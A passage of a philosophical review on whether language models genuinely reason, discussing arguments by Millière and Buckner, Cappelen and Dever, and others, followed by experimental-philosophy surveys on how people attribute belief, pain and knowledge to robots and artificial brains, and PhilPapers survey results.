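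This argument raises one doubt about process and another about meaning. Millière and Buckner would think the doubt about process risks what they call the "redescription fallacy". A model trained to predict the next token may do more than predict tokens, because the best way to predict them may be to work something out. For example, working out who committed the crime would help a model predict the last line of a detective story.

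Cappelen and Dever (2025) similarly argue in *Going Whole Hog* that people who call language models "just autocomplete" have to show that a description in terms of word prediction leaves nothing out. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he isn't *just* a basketball player, and a banknote is dyed fibre but is also worth a hundred dollars.

As evidence for their view, Floridi and colleagues note that models which did well on analogy puzzles often failed when researchers altered the puzzles. They compare such a model to a student who has learned only the template of a question. But they also say that the imitation becomes more convincing as models improve. If so, only evidence from inside a model, and never better answers, could count against their view. The experiment with Dallas and Texas counts against the claim that models only associate words, though it involved known facts and not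 a search for the best explanation.

A detective thinking about a case in her armchair is reasoning, even though she cannot test her theories there. Critics also object that models propose explanations without testing them against the world. This is true of models without tools, but it does not show that they cannot reason.

The doubt about meaning is harder to answer. A model could follow a sound procedure with "smoke" and "fire" even if neither word meant anything to it. Millière and Buckner describe one reply, which resembles Dretske's view that learning can give a state genuine content. Training a model on people's preferences favours internal states that help it give factually accurate answers, so those states may acquire the function of representing the world and not just other words. This reply depends on a disputed theory of content, and the experiments inside models don't show that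 the theory is true.

### Whether behaving like a reasoner is enough

Kempt and Lavie agree with Floridi and colleagues that language models imitate human reasoning, but conclude that the imitation is itself a form of reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say that understanding helps but isn't required. Children learn to reason partly by copying others before they understand the principles, and adults often use rules of thumb they couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie accept that a model's reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step can spoil everything that follows and the model lacks the common sense to detect the error.

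If "genuine" reasoning only means reliably reaching good answers, they are largely right. But they also say that reasoning models differ from parrots because they learn from their own output and correct themselves. This second claim is about how models reach their answers, and research on faithfulness suggests it is true in some cases and false in others. For example, it is false when a model works backwards from a user's suggestion, because the model is not learning from the steps it writes.

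Cappelen and Dever defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They argue that answering a question involves beliefs and intentions, so ChatGPT must have those too. They say their argument doesn't rely on functionalism, and they deny that looking inside a model can reveal its mental states. As for the models' mistakes, they point out that children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that children have minds.

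They are right that poor performance doesn't prove the absence of a mind, but their starting point is more doubtful. The ferry machine with its list of stored replies also seems to understand the traveller's question, and an observer at the counter couldn't tell it from a machine that compares the times. The obvious way to tell the two machines apart is to find out how each produces its replies.

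Millière and Buckner conclude that whether language models can reason depends partly on what one means by reasoning. If reasoning requires beliefs and a grasp of why the premises support the conclusion, as the Taking Condition implies, the case for language models is weak. If it requires only general procedures that respond to the structure of what a system represents, they think the evidence increasingly suggests that language models can reason, at least in principle.

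Some philosophers also expect a reasoner to answer for what it says. Robert Brandom argues that someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, which they must defend or withdraw when it conflicts with something else. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad restated the issue in more moral language, then supposed that research had contradicted one of the model's optimistic assumptions. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. This was one answer from one model, and many people are no better at admitting they were wrong.

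## Surveys of what people and philosophers judge

Whether a language model reasons depends partly on what "reasoning" means, and one way to find that out is to ask people when they would use the word. In two experiments published in 2010, the philosopher Bryce Huebner described four beings, each with a human or robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor (CPU). Each participant read about one of them and rated statements about its mental states on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

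In the first experiment, 95 people rated statements about belief and pain, such as "David believes that 2+2=4". In the second, 109 people rated statements about belief and happiness. Scientific American, which describes the robot as acting exactly like a human, reports that people were willing to say that it believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

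The table compares the ratings for each being with those for the ordinary human. "Lower" means that the difference was statistically significant.

| Being | Belief | Pain | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body with a CPU | No significant difference | Lower | Lower |
| Robot body with a human brain | No significant difference | Lower | No significant difference |
| Robot body with a CPU | No significant difference | Lower | Lower |

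The human body with a CPU resembles a person whose brain has been replaced, and the robot with a CPU resembles a being with an artificial brain. People seem to have attributed beliefs to both about as readily as to an ordinary human. They were much more divided about pain. Of the 25 people who read about the human with a CPU, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed, and 6 neither agreed nor disagreed.

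Only 22 to 29 people judged each being, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference in belief. In the first experiment, the difference between the ordinary human and the robot with a CPU was close to statistically significant, but the second experiment showed no sign of it.

Huebner concluded that people are functionalists about belief. A referee objected that this would require people to ascribe beliefs to anything with the right organisation, which judgments about four beings couldn't establish. Huebner replied that other studies had found people ascribing beliefs to animals, groups and supernatural beings. But those findings show only that people apply the word "believes" broadly, which a behaviourist would also expect. If all four beings behave alike, the experiments cannot show whether people are functionalists or behaviourists about belief.

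A belief that 2+2=4 also doesn't have to come from reasoning, since a child can learn it by heart. Researchers could find out how people use the verb "reason" by describing the two ferry machines, one that looks up its replies and one that compares the times, and asking which worked out that the ferry had gone.

### Whether people mean it literally

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without meaning that it has a mind, and Huebner's participants might have used "believes" in the same way. Researchers have had a similar argument about whether a robot can see.

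Justin Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* describes Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Jimmy picks out a box of the right colour and puts it in front of a door. In earlier experiments, Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but to deny that he felt pain.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that these people had said Jimmy saw the colour only because they had no other way to say that he had processed information about it. So they offered other descriptions, such as "detected green" and "identified the green box", and let people choose as many as seemed right. Only 7 of 25 people then said that Jimmy "saw green", compared with 16 of 28 who said it of Timmy, a human who did the same task.

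However, only half said that Timmy had *detected* green, although he couldn't have done the task without detecting it. Sytsma took this as a sign that the list of options was making people reluctant to agree. When he repeated the experiment with a blue box, 42% said that Jimmy "saw blue". When he changed the phrase to "saw the blue box", to match the other options, slightly more than half agreed.

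A small change in wording can therefore turn a minority answer into a majority one. Huebner's results may be just as sensitive to wording, because his participants had no option such as "David stores the information that 2+2=4". But when Arico and his colleagues asked people to rate sentences from figuratively true to literally true, people tended to treat statements like "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. If people literally mean that a corporation wants something, they may also literally mean that a robot believes something.

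### Thinking and feeling

Huebner's contrast between belief and feeling fits a larger study, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people compared pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, such as which of the two was more able to feel fear. The capacities fell into two groups. *Experience* included hunger, fear, pain and joy, and *agency* included memory, planning, self-control and thought.

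Reasoning is not on the Science News list, but it presumably belongs with thought and planning. If so, people can think of a being as good at reasoning without thinking of it as able to feel much. This counts against the idea that the ordinary concept of thinking obviously includes feeling, though thinking and feeling could still in fact depend on each other. Later researchers have questioned the division into two groups and proposed three, which they call body, heart and mind.

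What a being is made of seems to matter most when people judge feelings. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) asked people about silicon robots that looked and behaved just like newborn babies, koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. One study had 81 participants and another had 170, after excluding people who had misunderstood the story. In the baby version, a bee stings both Jane and her robot double, Jane-R, and participants rate whether each feels pain.

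People were much less willing to attribute sensations to the robots than to the living things the robots copied. Those who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to be even less willing, so the reluctance was probably not just a hasty reaction. But more people attributed sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think a Venus flytrap feels anything, and they accept that ordinary people can be wrong about such matters.

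They did not ask whether the robots had beliefs or could reason. They suggest that knowing a robot is made of different material might stop people from attributing pain to it, but not from attributing beliefs and preferences. One would expect this from Huebner's results.

### Surveys about Truetemp

Huebner asked people which mental states a being has. In surveys about Mr Truetemp, whose implanted thermometer gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, participants are asked whether such a belief counts as knowledge.

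In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American students a version without an implant. A falling rock knocks a man called Charles unconscious and rewires his brain so that he is always right about the temperature. Of the students with a Western background, 68% said that Charles only believes what the temperature is and does not know it, as did 88% of those with an East Asian background. Every part of Charles's brain is natural, so a dislike of silicon cannot explain the students' answers.

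The difference between the groups may not be real. Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the study with new participants and reported in 2015 that he did not find the cultural differences.

The order in which people read the cases seems to have a more reliable effect. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about someone who relied on a lucky guess, and less willing after reading about someone with excellent scientific evidence. The psychologist Jennifer Wright found a similar effect in 2010, but people's answers about clear cases of knowledge and ignorance stayed much the same whatever the order.

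None of these surveys asked whether Truetemp had *inferred* the temperature. According to most of the theories of inference, he had not, because he has no premises, whatever he is compared with. Someone could change their mind about whether he knows the temperature and still agree that he did not infer it.

### What philosophers think

The largest survey of philosophers' opinions took place in October and November 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* covers 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those invited. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, choose more than one, or reject the options, so the percentages for a question need not add up to 100%. The questions in the table come from an additional set, and roughly 1,000 respondents answered each one.

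| Question | Answers | What it did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right theory of consciousness? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% | Whether functionalism is true of belief or reasoning |
| Does the Chinese Room understand? | No 67%, yes 18% | Whether a different machine could understand |
| If a digital emulation replaces someone's brain, does the person survive? | No 54%, yes 27% | Whether the emulation could reason |
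| Are some current AI systems conscious? | No 82%, yes 3% | Whether they could reason without being conscious |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% | What such systems would be made of |

Functionalism is the most popular of the five theories of consciousness, but only a third of respondents favour it. More might favour it as a theory of reasoning, since some philosophers accept functionalism about belief but think experience needs something more.

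The answers about the Chinese Room and future AI are compatible. Searle himself denied that the room understands but allowed that an artificial machine could think. Philosophers gave their answers about current AI two years before the release of ChatGPT, and they may have changed their minds in either direction since then.

The question about emulation is the easiest to misread, because philosophers who answer "death" agree that the original person dies but may disagree about the emulation. One may believe that it is a new person who reasons perfectly well, while another may think that it is not a person at all.

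Other questions in the PhilPapers survey are more relevant to reasoning. Asked about propositional attitudes, which include beliefs and desires, 46% of respondents described them as representational, 31% as dispositional and only 7% as phenomenal. Asked what makes a mental state be about something, 35% favoured causal or teleological theories, 15% favoured theories based on interpretation and 13% favoured theories based on experience.

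These figures suggest that few philosophers think belief *consists in* experience. Anyone who argues that an artificial brain without experience could have no premises to reason from must rely on a view of this kind. Some respondents may still think that only a conscious being could have beliefs, which the survey did not cover.

Agreement among philosophers could be evidence if they tend to discover the truth. The survey's organisers say it isn't clear whether philosophers do, and don't claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth. A majority view is also only as good as the arguments for it, and the two thirds who deny that the Chinese Room understands still need an answer to the systems reply.

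### Whether intuitions are evidence

An *intuition* in this debate is a judgement about a case that someone makes without deriving it from a theory, such as the judgement that a network of water pipes could not understand Chinese. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such judgements deserve. In the PhilPapers survey, 49% thought that intuition-based philosophy was among the most useful or important methods and 29% rejected it. Experimental philosophy, which includes surveys like Huebner's, had less support, with 33% in favour and 36% against.

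Critics argue that a judgement is poor evidence about a case if it changes for reasons unrelated to the case. Reading about a lucky guess beforehand, for example, doesn't change how Truetemp's thermometer works. The choice of words may also distort judgements. *Zombie Intuitions* examines "philosophical zombies", beings physically identical to people but without experience. It proposes that when a word has several related senses, readers can draw conclusions from the most familiar sense even when the context rules those conclusions out. People who know that philosophical zombies behave normally might still be influenced by the zombies in films.

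The word "robot" could mislead people in a similar way. Many of the robots they have heard of are clumsy or cold, and people may keep that impression even when told that this one behaves exactly like a human. Huebner makes a related complaint about Searle's beer cans and water pipes. He thinks these examples make it hard to see how similar the system's organisation would be to a brain's, so the sense that such a thing could not think may be only a failure of imagination.

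Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. This counts against defending intuitions on the grounds that philosophers have had practice with such cases and are less easily swayed. A better defence is that unstable judgements are mostly about borderline cases, as Wright's results suggest. Clear cases don't need a survey to settle them, such as the judgement that the clerk who compares two times has reasoned and that a roulette wheel has not.

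Some philosophers reply that they don't rely on intuitions. Many philosophers of mind told Huebner this when he presented his paper at a conference, which surprised him because he could list well-known papers in the field that seemed to rely on them. Both sides have a point. Lehrer gave a reason for denying that Truetemp has knowledge, and a reliabilist can dispute that reason without consulting anyone's intuitions. Searle's claim about the water pipes depends much more on whether readers share his reaction.

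Artificial brains are hard to judge by intuition because people learned the word "reasons" from creatures that have living brains, behave intelligently and have experiences. When a thought experiment separates these features, past use of the word may not determine whether it still applies. The near-even split over whether a human with a CPU feels pain could reflect this. If it does, surveying more people would measure the split more precisely but would not show which side is right.
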